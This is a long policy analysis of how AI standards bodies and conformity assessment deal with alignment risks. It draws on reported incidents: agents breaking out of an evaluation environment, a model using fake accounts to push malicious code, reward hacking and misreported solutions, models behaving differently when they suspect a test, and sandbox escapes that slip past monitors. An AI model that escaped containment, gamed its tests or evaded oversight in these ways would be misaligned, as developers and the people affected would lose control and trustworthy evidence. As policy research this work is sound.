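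For Hugging Face, the breach was an attack that fits ETSI's threat analysis easily, with the agents as threat agents and the platform as the asset. OpenAI's analysts would have had to list the agents they were testing as threat agents. That fits ETSI's terms better here than it would for a coding assistant, because an agent whose hacking skills are under test is arguably "in adversarial mode". If no person wanted the breach, the agents also match ETSI's note about an AI that is both threat source and threat actor. EN 304 223 covers a company's internal evaluations, since it exempts only academics whose systems will not be deployed. But its binding rule on security testing by developers applies to models they release, and the release may come after the evaluation that went wrong.

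It is harder to call the event a management failure without knowing what the company had written down. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it. Under the standard, the break-in is certainly a deviation from the expected, but it is a nonconformity only if the company failed to meet a requirement, including one it had set for itself. Hugging Face, the victim, also fits awkwardly into the required risk assessment because it is another organisation, not an individual or a society. The impact assessment may not apply, since an internal evaluation isn't clearly a deployment, an intended use or a foreseeable misuse.

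The event barely counts as a product risk. Nobody had placed these agents on the market for the evaluation, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. JTC 21 would also count harm only if there were an injury or an interference with fundamental rights, such as exposure of users' personal data. Its logging draft covers earlier stages than the rest of its work. The draft requires systems to be able to record events throughout their life cycle, and a note includes events during development and field tests. But it defines traceability under the Act as the ability to check a system against "the version placed on the market", and an agent that is never placed on the market has no such version.

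Functional safety engineers would probably ask what failed. TS 8200 defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". The agents were being tested on hacking and they hacked, so they had hardly lost that ability. The isolation did fail, because it was meant to keep the agents in. The engineers would therefore treat the event as a functional failure of the containment and look for the defect in the environment before they looked at the agents. TS 8200 applies to the whole life cycle, including evaluations. The agents were also "out of control" in its sense if they would not have obeyed an instruction to stop. IEEE 7009 could apply too, because it covers the development of fail-safe mechanisms as well as their use, but somebody would have to decide that leaving the test environment counts as a malfunction.

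Under IEEE 7000, the break-in would breach a value requirement if the team had written a relevant one, such as that an agent must not enter systems whose owners have not agreed to the test. To write it, the team would have had to think of Hugging Face as a stakeholder in an experiment that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI. The method could be applied to an evaluation, but it starts with a description of a system and the people it will affect in use.

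The attack and the failed containment are the best descriptions, but both omit that the agents seem to have been looking for information about their own scoring. An alignment researcher would investigate that first. ETSI's method is the only one of the five that includes motive, but it covers how strong the motive is, not what the agent is trying to get. An engineer who repaired the isolation and left the training unchanged would have closed the case with the same motive still present in the model.

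### Whether the existing clauses were enough

A security engineer could object that none of this calls for new concepts. EN 304 223 already requires limited permissions, separate environments and logs, and an agent that cannot reach the outside world cannot break into another company, whatever its goal. On this view, the events of July 2026 show that people should follow the rules they already have. The standard is voluntary, however, and was then only seven months old. National bodies had until 30 September to adopt it.

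A stronger barrier would very likely have prevented this break-in, and it would be a mistake to neglect access controls while waiting for a theory of motives.

But the clauses require less than the objection implies. The permissions clause limits the permissions a company grants its AI system on other systems. OpenAI could not grant its agents permission to break into Hugging Face, so a company could comply with the clause and still have agents that take access nobody gave them. The separation clause covers environments "for development and model tuning", which may or may not include evaluation. The logging clause doesn't require anyone to analyse the records, so a company could comply without using its logs to stop an agent.

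The larger difficulty is that ETSI requires technical controls "to ensure separation" but doesn't specify what those controls must withstand. If "ensure" means that separation must never fail, every escape breaches the requirement and the objection is true by definition, but this reading doesn't help an engineer design the controls beforehand. If it means that reasonable controls are in place, an assessor could have approved an environment a month before agents escaped from it.

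Reasonable controls against accidents may be weak against a search. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and attempts are independent. One agent that makes 10 attempts gets out with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If 1,000 agents make 10 attempts each, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. If the agents learn from one another's attempts, independence fails and the figure could be higher. An engineer who expects a stray process to hit the barrier now and then would accept it, while one who expects the agents to look for a way out would not.

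The missing requirement is therefore one for how strong a barrier must be, given the agent behind it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has a version for deployed models, under which the operator must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model if its capabilities exceed what the safeguards were designed for. It also rules out giving an AI system problems beyond its validated range. That rule is hard to apply to evaluations, because their purpose is to find out where the range ends. For evaluations, the developer would have to assume the worst about the agent and test the barrier before testing the model. ETSI could bring this into its threat modelling by adding one example, a developer's own agent leaving its test environment, alongside data poisoning and model inversion.

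## Conformity: what an audit, a test or a certificate can show

A company that says its AI agent is harmless, or that its barriers can contain the agent, has to give other people a reason to believe it. The formal way to do this is conformity assessment, in which the company, or somebody checking on it, shows that a product or organisation meets specified requirements through a declaration, audit, test or certificate. An October 2025 JTC 21 draft, reproduced by iTeh Standards, defines conformity as "fulfilment of a requirement". An assessor can therefore confirm only what somebody thought to require. For example, a company can keep its certificate even if its coding agent habitually edits its tests, as long as no requirement covers that behaviour.

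### What each body's scheme certifies

| Scheme | Object of the assessment | Example of a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An organisation's processes | The provider of the benefit claims agent assesses its AI risks and reviews its results |
| AI Act conformity assessment, supported by harmonised standards | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | The provider can declare that the claims agent meets the Act's requirements |
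| ETSI TS 104 216 | The security provisions of EN 304 223 | The agent has only the permissions it needs |
| Functional safety assessment under IEC 61508 | A safety function | The warehouse robot's protective stop meets its safety integrity level |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product or service, against ethical criteria | The claims agent meets criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy |

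ETSI wrote TS 104 216 so that assessors could check systems against the provisions of its baseline security standard. Some of those provisions are easy to check. For example, an assessor can compare the claims agent's permissions with its tasks and see whether it can reach anything it doesn't need. The result is narrow, but the permissions stay the same whether or not the agent suspects a test. A switch that cuts a robot's power also works the same way whether or not the robot suspects one. IEEE's four criteria (transparency, accountability, bias and privacy) cover more of what the public worries about, but none addresses whether a system pursues the goal its developers intended.

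### Audits under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO writes standards but certifies nobody. Private certification bodies audit companies, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In an initial audit, the auditors first examine mainly documents and the company's readiness, then, in a second stage, check whether people follow the processes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one surveillance audit a year.

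Several AI developers have certificates for their AI management systems. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own in January 2025, from the certification body Schellman. In both cases the auditors certified the company's management system within a stated scope, but did not certify that any model behaves well.

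An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident doesn't show that Anthropic's certificate was wrong, because the certificate isn't a statement about the model. An auditor would ask whether the company investigated and changed its controls where necessary, and Anthropic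 did publish an investigation.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company has 400 risk assessments, of which 20 are seriously deficient, and the auditor reads 10 at random. The chance of missing all 20 is about 60 per cent.

In July 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for auditors. It adds requirements, including competence in AI, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. An auditor who knows about reward hacking is more likely to question the coding agent's 93 per cent pass rate. But even a competent auditor can't add requirements for the company to meet. If the company follows a measurement method that looks reasonable, the auditor may suspect a problem but have no nonconformity to record.

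### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

EN 18286, the first standard supporting the AI Act, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. When the standard came out, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said, "This standard changes everything." Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

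That citation changes the provider's legal position because the presumption of conformity in effect reverses the burden of proof, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. A provider that follows the standard doesn't have to prove that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, while one that chooses another route does. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office let it be known in May 2024 that the international standard only partly matched the Act as adopted.

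However, the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. The Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight and accuracy are in other articles, and JTC 21 is still working on the standards for those, prEN 18228 and prEN 18229. Authorities can therefore presume that the claims agent's provider manages quality properly without presuming anything about the agent's decisions.

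In its October 2025 draft, JTC 21 also gave "quality" an unusual meaning, where it "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. A factory quality manager would start with what the customer needs, but under JTC 21's reading, reward hacking is a quality problem only if it leads to a breach of the Act. The draft's definition of a complaint is more helpful because it covers a statement that a system "has caused or is causing harm". A tenant who complains that a claim was wrongly closed provides evidence from ordinary use, which no test can fully replace.

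Who assesses an AI system depends on the product. For AI in a medical device that already needs outside assessment, BSI (2026) lists an audit and continuing surveillance of the quality system, a review of the technical documentation, and verification of models and datasets. The provider of an agent that decides on public benefits carries out the whole assessment itself.

### What failure-free tests prove

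Testing seems to offer more direct evidence than an audit, and statisticians can calculate how much. Suppose the provider tries the claims agent on *n* past claims and finds no wrongful closure. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

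(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The tested agent may still fail, and if the city handles 20,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would harm 20 tenants a year. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

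For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. To show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit for the highest safety integrity level, an engineer would need

3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours,

or some 34,000 years. This is one reason functional safety engineers rely so much on working methods. AI developers have an advantage here, because they can run a million copies of a software agent and accumulate the hours in under two weeks. The copies would have to face independent situations, though, and the test would miss any fault that takes a month to develop.

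For AI, then, the number of trials is often the easy part. The calculation also depends on several premises:

- The tests resemble use. Three thousand online claims reveal little about claims that arrive by post.
- The system stays the same. If the provider retrains the agent, or another company updates the language model underneath it, the old trials no longer count in full.
- Somebody recognises every failure. An informative annex to IEC 61508, which uses the same kind of calculation for software, includes this among its conditions. A grader who accepts edited tests will record a reward-hacking agent as failure-free.
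- The system does not behave differently because it is being tested.

The last premise is the one least familiar to engineers. Let *k* be the failure rate in tests divided by the failure rate in use. The bound on failures in use then becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*kn*).

If *k* is 1, this is the original result. If the agent fails a fifth as often in tests as in use, 3,000 clean trials give a bound of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1. If it never fails in tests, *k* is zero and no number of trials gives a bound. An engineer can't simply measure *k* before release, because that requires knowing the failure rate in use, which the test was meant to measure.

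### Models that suspect a test

By late 2026 nobody could safely assume that *k* was 1 for the most capable models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported on the AISI publication in Chinese.

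The figure is easy to over-interpret, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not have concluded that it is in one, and may not act on that conclusion if it has. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model is being tested. A model can be fully aware and fully invariant, in which case *k* is 1 and its awareness doesn't make the tests less informative.

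The 96 per cent figure implies that an evaluator needs separate evidence of invariance. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever the thought occurs to it and never has the thought in ordinary use. Only 4 per cent of trials would then be informative, so 3,000 clean trials would count as only 120 and the bound would be 2.5 per cent. The institute's figure is not evidence that this is happening, but it doesn't rule it out.

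In Anthropic's own audits, cheema reports, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. This evidence is closer to what an assessor needs, but cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

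*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task designed to offer a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, lowering the figure from 57 to 53 per cent. The results suggest that a model's beliefs about testing can change its behaviour a lot, and that this effect can appear between one version and the next, though peralice calls the work very tentative. The ratio of 7 to 34 isn't a value for *k*, because both conditions were tests.

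The same post reports that Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate near zero in almost every environment of peralice's benchmark, so a certificate based only on the honeypot scores would have looked excellent. Peralice at first took the flagged runs for grader errors, but on closer inspection found that the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. The model also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that was not a honeypot.

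Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the argument that such a test overstates the danger because the model thought nobody would get hurt. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A failed test seems to deserve more weight than a passed one, because it shows that the model can do the harmful thing, and a model may pass only because it noticed the test.

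The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the difference. OpenAI also acknowledges the general problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses in tests, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

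An assessor could rely on monitoring in use instead, but that evidence is weakening as well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as the extent to which a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable, and find that many of the properties it depends on are declining. In one simulation, according to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave the weakest sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes occurred in at most about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, and it caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

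### Whether alignment is like fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell argue that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights through technical standards. Harmonised standards work by setting thresholds, such as how long a door must resist fire. A threshold for discrimination would set an official level of acceptable discrimination, which the law does not recognise. Whether a violation has occurred depends on context, and a judge has to decide.

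Even the choice of fairness measure is a value judgement. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for jobs, and 50 of the younger and 20 of the older applicants are qualified. A recruitment tool shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It shortlists 45 younger people, of whom 40 are qualified (89 per cent), and 24 older people, of whom 16 are qualified (67 per cent). The tool is fair by error rates, but a shortlisted older applicant is less likely to be qualified than a shortlisted younger one. Gornet and Maxwell expect manufacturers to display whichever measure makes them look best, and including that measure in a standard would give it extra authority.

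The part of the argument about judges mostly doesn't apply to reward hacking. Whether a coding agent edited its tests is a question of fact, and an engineer can often settle it from the file history. Thresholds are also less objectionable for reward hacking. A company could reasonably tolerate such edits in 1 of every 10,000 tasks if reviewers catch them, but it could hardly announce a tolerable rate of racial discrimination.

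Misspecified objectives are closer to the rights case. The city and the tenants would disagree about whether fast closure is what people wanted from the claims agent, and a private committee has no special authority to choose between them. Loss of control raises a similar difficulty, because a threshold would set a level of danger for people who never agreed to it. The worry about flattering measures applies to all of these risks, as the honeypot scores suggest.

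Alignment also poses a difficulty absent from Gornet and Maxwell's examples, because an AI agent may respond to being measured. An auditor who calculates error rates from a conventional recruitment tool's past decisions doesn't change those decisions. A court or parliament could choose which fairness measure to use, but it couldn't settle whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

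### The case for certifying the process

Gornet and Maxwell still see a use for standards that describe good processes, provide common measures and require disclosure. The European consumer body ANEC welcomed EN 18286 on similar grounds. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

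Industry has long certified processes when it can't inspect the result. Checking a surgical instrument for bacteria means opening the sterile pack, and a manufacturer would have to open three million clean packs to show a contamination rate below one in a million. So manufacturers validate the steriliser instead. Suppose steam kills 90 per cent of the most resistant spores every 1.5 minutes. Twelve tenfold reductions, which take 18 minutes, would bring a million spores down to a one-in-a-million chance of a single survivor. ISO 9001 requires companies to validate production processes in this way when they can't verify the output afterwards.

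The method works because microbiologists know how heat affects spores. Nobody knows a comparable law connecting a training procedure with the goals of the finished model, so a certificate for the procedure can't yield a failure rate. This seriously weakens the case for process certification, but some parts of the process are linked clearly enough to the outcome to be worth checking. If a company's records show that it rewarded the claims agent for every closed claim, an assessor has found a cause of wrongful closures without running a test, and the agent had no opportunity to hide it.

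Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that a developer should be able to support four claims about a model that might subvert its developers' control: training did not reward subversion, strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it while the company used it internally, and the developer would detect reasoning aimed at it. Only the second claim depends mainly on tests, so a model's awareness of being tested would not undermine all four. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also combines claims about training, covert capabilities and monitoring, and acknowledges as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. An auditor could examine arguments like these, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to make them.

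Timing is another reason to look at the process. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A conformity assessment just before release has the same limitation.

Companies can behave differently under inspection too. Gornet and Maxwell mention seriously defective breast implants that carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product complies with EU law. The French manufacturer, PIP, filled them with industrial silicone and hid the evidence before its certifier's announced visits. The EU responded by introducing unannounced audits of medical device makers. Apollo proposes going further for AI, with outside evaluators who work inside the developer and have the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to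 do such work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but an evaluator who is present throughout training is harder to prepare for than an annual audit. No heading in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 mentions such an arrangement.

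## Whether the home field, the legal mandate or the membership explains the differences

The standards bodies leave different things out. ETSI's threat analysis does not easily cover harm that has no attacker, SC 42's management standard lets each company decide which risks it has, and JTC 21 doesn't count purely financial losses as harm. The committees' home fields could explain these differences, but so could the laws they worked under, the people who took part and when they wrote.

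### The home-field argument, step by step

The argument is older than AI. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that classification systems preserve practical decisions long after people have forgotten them. One of their examples is the international list of causes of death, which began with about 200 categories because that was how many fitted on an Austrian census form. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that because auditors need something they can audit, organisations produce procedures and records for them, and the auditors end up checking those more than the work itself.

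Applied to AI standards, the argument runs as follows:

1. A committee that takes up a new subject starts from the definitions and document structures it already has.
2. Those definitions influence which dangers its members think of and have somewhere to write down.
3. Members prefer requirements that an assessor can check by familiar methods.
4. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal fits the old definitions badly, and familiar tests may not detect it.
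5. The committee therefore omits the risk or covers it only with a general clause, and what it omits depends on its home field.

There is good evidence for the first step. ETSI extended a telecoms method from 2003, and JTC 21 adapted sentences from the medical device standard almost word for word. Drafters also describe working this way. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis, quotes a JTC 21 expert on how people learn the job: "You imitate a lot." Another expert complained that Europe had adopted SC 42's AI vocabulary, in which transparency concerns a system's outputs and not the system itself. European drafters who want the term to cover the system as well now have to work around that definition.

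The second step is less secure. ISO 31000's definition of risk is broad enough to cover a coding agent that edits its own tests, yet SC 42's management standard doesn't address such cases. The functional safety report discusses reward hacking even though its drafters inherited no heading for it. New people can also change the categories if they take part and press for changes. Bowker and Star describe nurses who won a place in an official classification for work that hospital records had ignored, including the use of humour with patients.

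On the third step, one of Gornet's interviewees said, "In the IT world, we believe that ethics cannot be standardised", because it isn't tangible. This belief about what a standard can contain comes from the IT profession, but not everyone on the committee shares it. Another expert thought a standard could set the conditions for making ethical decisions without prescribing the decisions.

The argument is weakest at its last step. None of the bodies' standards deals with test awareness by name, whether the drafters came from telecoms, product safety or industrial control. Differences between fields could explain why the standards have different gaps, but not a gap they all share. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if it attributes a security committee's omission of loss of control to the committee's background, and its inclusion to ideas brought in from outside. The comparisons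 that matter therefore hold at least one of the possible causes constant.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. On 23 June 2025, it replaced that request with decision C(2025) 3871, which follows the final Act. The new decision kept the original request's ten subjects and set a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. The subjects cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, together with quality management and conformity assessment. The decision doesn't mention the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

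The Commission also requires JTC 21 to treat risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and forbids it to define terms in ways that contradict the Act. JTC 21 may build on ISO and IEC standards only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

These instructions explain much of why JTC 21 and SC 42 define risk differently. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about 80 per cent of JTC 21's experts also work in SC 42. If that is even roughly right, many of the same people accepted a definition in SC 42 that they rejected in JTC 21. An expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory, for *Bias baked in* (2025), that nobody had challenged SC 42's definition until JTC 21 considered it in a regulatory setting. Hennessy and Mügge heard much the same in two interviews. All these witnesses are anonymous, so the two accounts may rest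 partly on the same people. However, the Commission confirmed in writing that it considered ISO/IEC 42001 misaligned on this point.

This is the clearest case of a mandate overriding a committee's habits. It weakens the home-field argument less than it seems to, because the Act defines risk the way product safety engineers do. The mandate brought their idea of risk into a committee full of people from another field.

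The mandate also did not prevent JTC 21 from dealing with reward hacking. The Commission defined accuracy as the capability of an AI system "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The benefit claims agent is statistically accurate, but under the Commission's definition an assessor could reasonably ask whether closing claims was the task. The Commission also wants providers to validate their accuracy measures reliably. JTC 21 therefore has the authority to require evidence that a high score comes from doing the intended work. If the finished accuracy standard contains no such requirement, the mandate does not explain the omission.

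The mandate explains nothing about the older texts from ETSI and SC 42, because no law had asked for them.

### How far the Commission can steer

Hennessy and Mügge studied how the EU keeps control over rules it asks private bodies to write. They compared CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO/IEC, using more than 50 documents and ten off-the-record interviews. The interviewees were people willing to talk, so they are not a representative sample. They identified eleven tactics in six groups: legal authority, persuasion, negotiation, material support, support through endorsement and coordination, and negative measures such as withdrawing recognition.

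The Commission has more power over the European bodies than over ISO and IEC. It recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in law, helps to fund them and decides whether to cite their harmonised standards in the Official Journal. ISO and IEC would lose some credibility without EU recognition, but they could carry on working.

The European Commission has been unusually involved in the drafting of AI standards. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, it says seven of its officials are observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. The Commission also decided to assess the finished standards itself, a job it usually gives to outside consultants. It insists that its officials explain the law and don't write the standards.

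In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC went further, suspending their normal consensus process for six delayed drafts and handing them to a small drafting group. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented. They suspect pressure from the Commission but don't claim to have shown it. A Commission official told them that people win arguments in a standards committee only by knowing the subject, not by political pressure. Officials have an interest in describing their influence that way, but this account fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. The Commission can reject a finished standard, but in a working group it has to persuade engineers who may know more about the technology.

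The study shows that the Commission can change what a committee covers. It doesn't link any clause on alignment-relevant risks to that power, because it examines political control through disputes over fundamental rights and foreign influence. The Commission's power affects whether a committee covers reward hacking or test awareness only if officials think to use it for those risks.

### Why the Commission passed over ETSI

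ETSI has worked on AI security since 2019, so it was an obvious candidate for at least the cybersecurity part of the request. But the Commission addressed the request to CEN and CENELEC alone. Gornet reports that observers took this as an attempt to limit foreign influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports a concern that American and Chinese companies had become dominant at ETSI.

In its 2022 strategy on standardisation, the Commission had publicly objected to "uneven voting power" for certain corporate interests, particularly at ETSI, where a company's votes rise with its turnover. An EU regulation of December 2022 then reserved decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies. ETSI changed its rules accordingly, but the Commission's request for AI standards still went to the other two European standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge also found that ETSI's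 income from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut, so it may be unrelated to the dispute.

The Commission objected to who could vote, and there is no sign that it distrusted telecoms engineers' ideas about AI. In this case the membership determined the mandate, so the two are not separate explanations.

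The exclusion can't have turned ETSI towards attackers, since the first AI threat ontology came out in January 2022, more than a year before the request. It may have helped keep ETSI focused on them. The 2025 decision requires CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, above all on cybersecurity, though it also mentions testing and standards for particular sectors. A body that hopes to contribute under those terms has good reason to keep working on security. If ETSI had received the whole request, it would have had to write about harm to people's health and rights, whatever its engineers were used to.

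### Who takes part

Testing the influence of JTC 21's members requires knowing who they are, but CEN and CENELEC publish no list, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity. When asked whether this allowed enough democratic control, the European Commission answered that transparency was a key principle of standardisation (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025).

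Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 143 people who appeared to take part in JTC 21.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55 per cent. The group acknowledges that the list is incomplete but sees no reason to expect a bias, though the list probably overrepresents consultants. They sell their knowledge of standards, so they gain more than most people from mentioning the committee on LinkedIn. One of Gornet's interviewees complained about people who advertise their role without ever having contributed.

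The list also leaves people out, which makes the business share of 55 per cent much less certain than it looks. Gornet found 218 people registered in a single working group, so JTC 21 must have had at least that many. If it had exactly 218, including all 143 on the list, the business share could be anywhere from 36 per cent (78/218), if none of the other 75 worked for a company or consultancy, to 70 per cent (153/218), if all of them did. The true committee was probably larger, which widens the range further, but business is clearly a large presence.

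Gornet had better data for one working group, WG 4, because she had joined the French standards body and could see the membership register. She classed three in four WG 4 members as private sector, a category that covered everyone outside government and universities, including consumer groups and trade unions. Transnational companies accounted for almost a third.

Registration is also a poor guide to who writes the standards. For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Herman interviewed 16 of the committee's experts, one of whom thought that only about fifteen people were really active across all the working groups. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people actually write the standards there. If these estimates are right, a few determined people could get reward hacking into a draft or keep it out.

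Large companies can be among those few by joining through subsidiaries in several countries, paying staff to attend every meeting and arriving with a company policy that becomes the first draft. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Academics often struggle to pay for travel, and some of Gornet's interviewees worked on standards in their spare time. On similar grounds, Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should take charge where digital standards are politically contested, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

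Commercial interest explains rather well why these documents often use "should" where "shall" would cost money. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC standards often remained recommendations because of lobbying, since requirements are expensive for industry. This would account equally well for the weak monitoring provisions in ETSI's baseline standard and the optional advice in ISO/IEC 42001.

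A company that wants a cheap standard has no obvious reason to let the drafters mention data poisoning but not reward hacking, since either mention would be only a recommendation. Large technology companies also know more about reward hacking than most participants, so their knowledge should have made a mention of it more likely. The choice of examples makes more sense if the drafters were mainly security engineers and risk managers who listed the problems they dealt with at work. That is also an explanation by membership, but it hardly competes with the home-field explanation, because a field can influence a text only through documents and people.

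Gornet's interviews suggest that the bodies share another field, standardisation itself. She sorted her 16 interviewees into six computer scientists, five specialists in standardisation and five people from law, social science or interest groups. The specialists in standardisation often work on several subjects at once, and one of them admitted to being "technologically obsolete". They know how to write a standard and get it approved. For them, a requirement that resembles earlier ones is a safe choice. If such people are common in all the bodies, they could help explain why the gaps are so similar.

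### When the committees wrote

Many of the texts are older than the AI agents they now have to cover. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that generative AI "did not even exist" as a concern when JTC 21 started work in 2021. Another said that producing a standard takes almost three years, and wondered whether some would be obsolete before they came out.

If the committees had simply written too early, later texts should deal better with AI systems that go wrong by themselves.

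| Date | Text | Treatment of alignment-relevant risks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | IEEE's discussion chapter on superintelligence | Names three of the four |
| January 2022 | ETSI's first AI threat ontology | Concentrates on attackers and narrow AI |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | General clauses |
| January 2024 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Names reward hacking |
| December 2025 | ETSI's EN 304 223 | General clauses, with attacks as examples |
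| May 2026 | JTC 21's draft, prEN 18228 | General clauses on hazards |

There is no such improvement. The earliest text in the table has the widest coverage, and the two most recent have general clauses.

Publication dates are misleading because a new text can have old contents. EN 304 223 grew out of earlier British guidance, and JTC 21 took much of its draft's structure from a medical device standard. Defenders of the timing explanation can make this point, but they would then have to accept most of the home-field argument, because the age of the borrowed material would matter more than the date of writing.

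A better version depends on when a danger became established rather than when it was first described. Researchers had described reward hacking by 2016, but mostly in games and simulations. A committee that has to agree by consensus and may rely on consolidated findings can reasonably wait until ordinary products show the problem. Car engineers did roughly this when driver assistance systems caused hazards without any fault. On this account, the silence about test awareness is unsurprising, since much of the evidence from commercial models is very recent.

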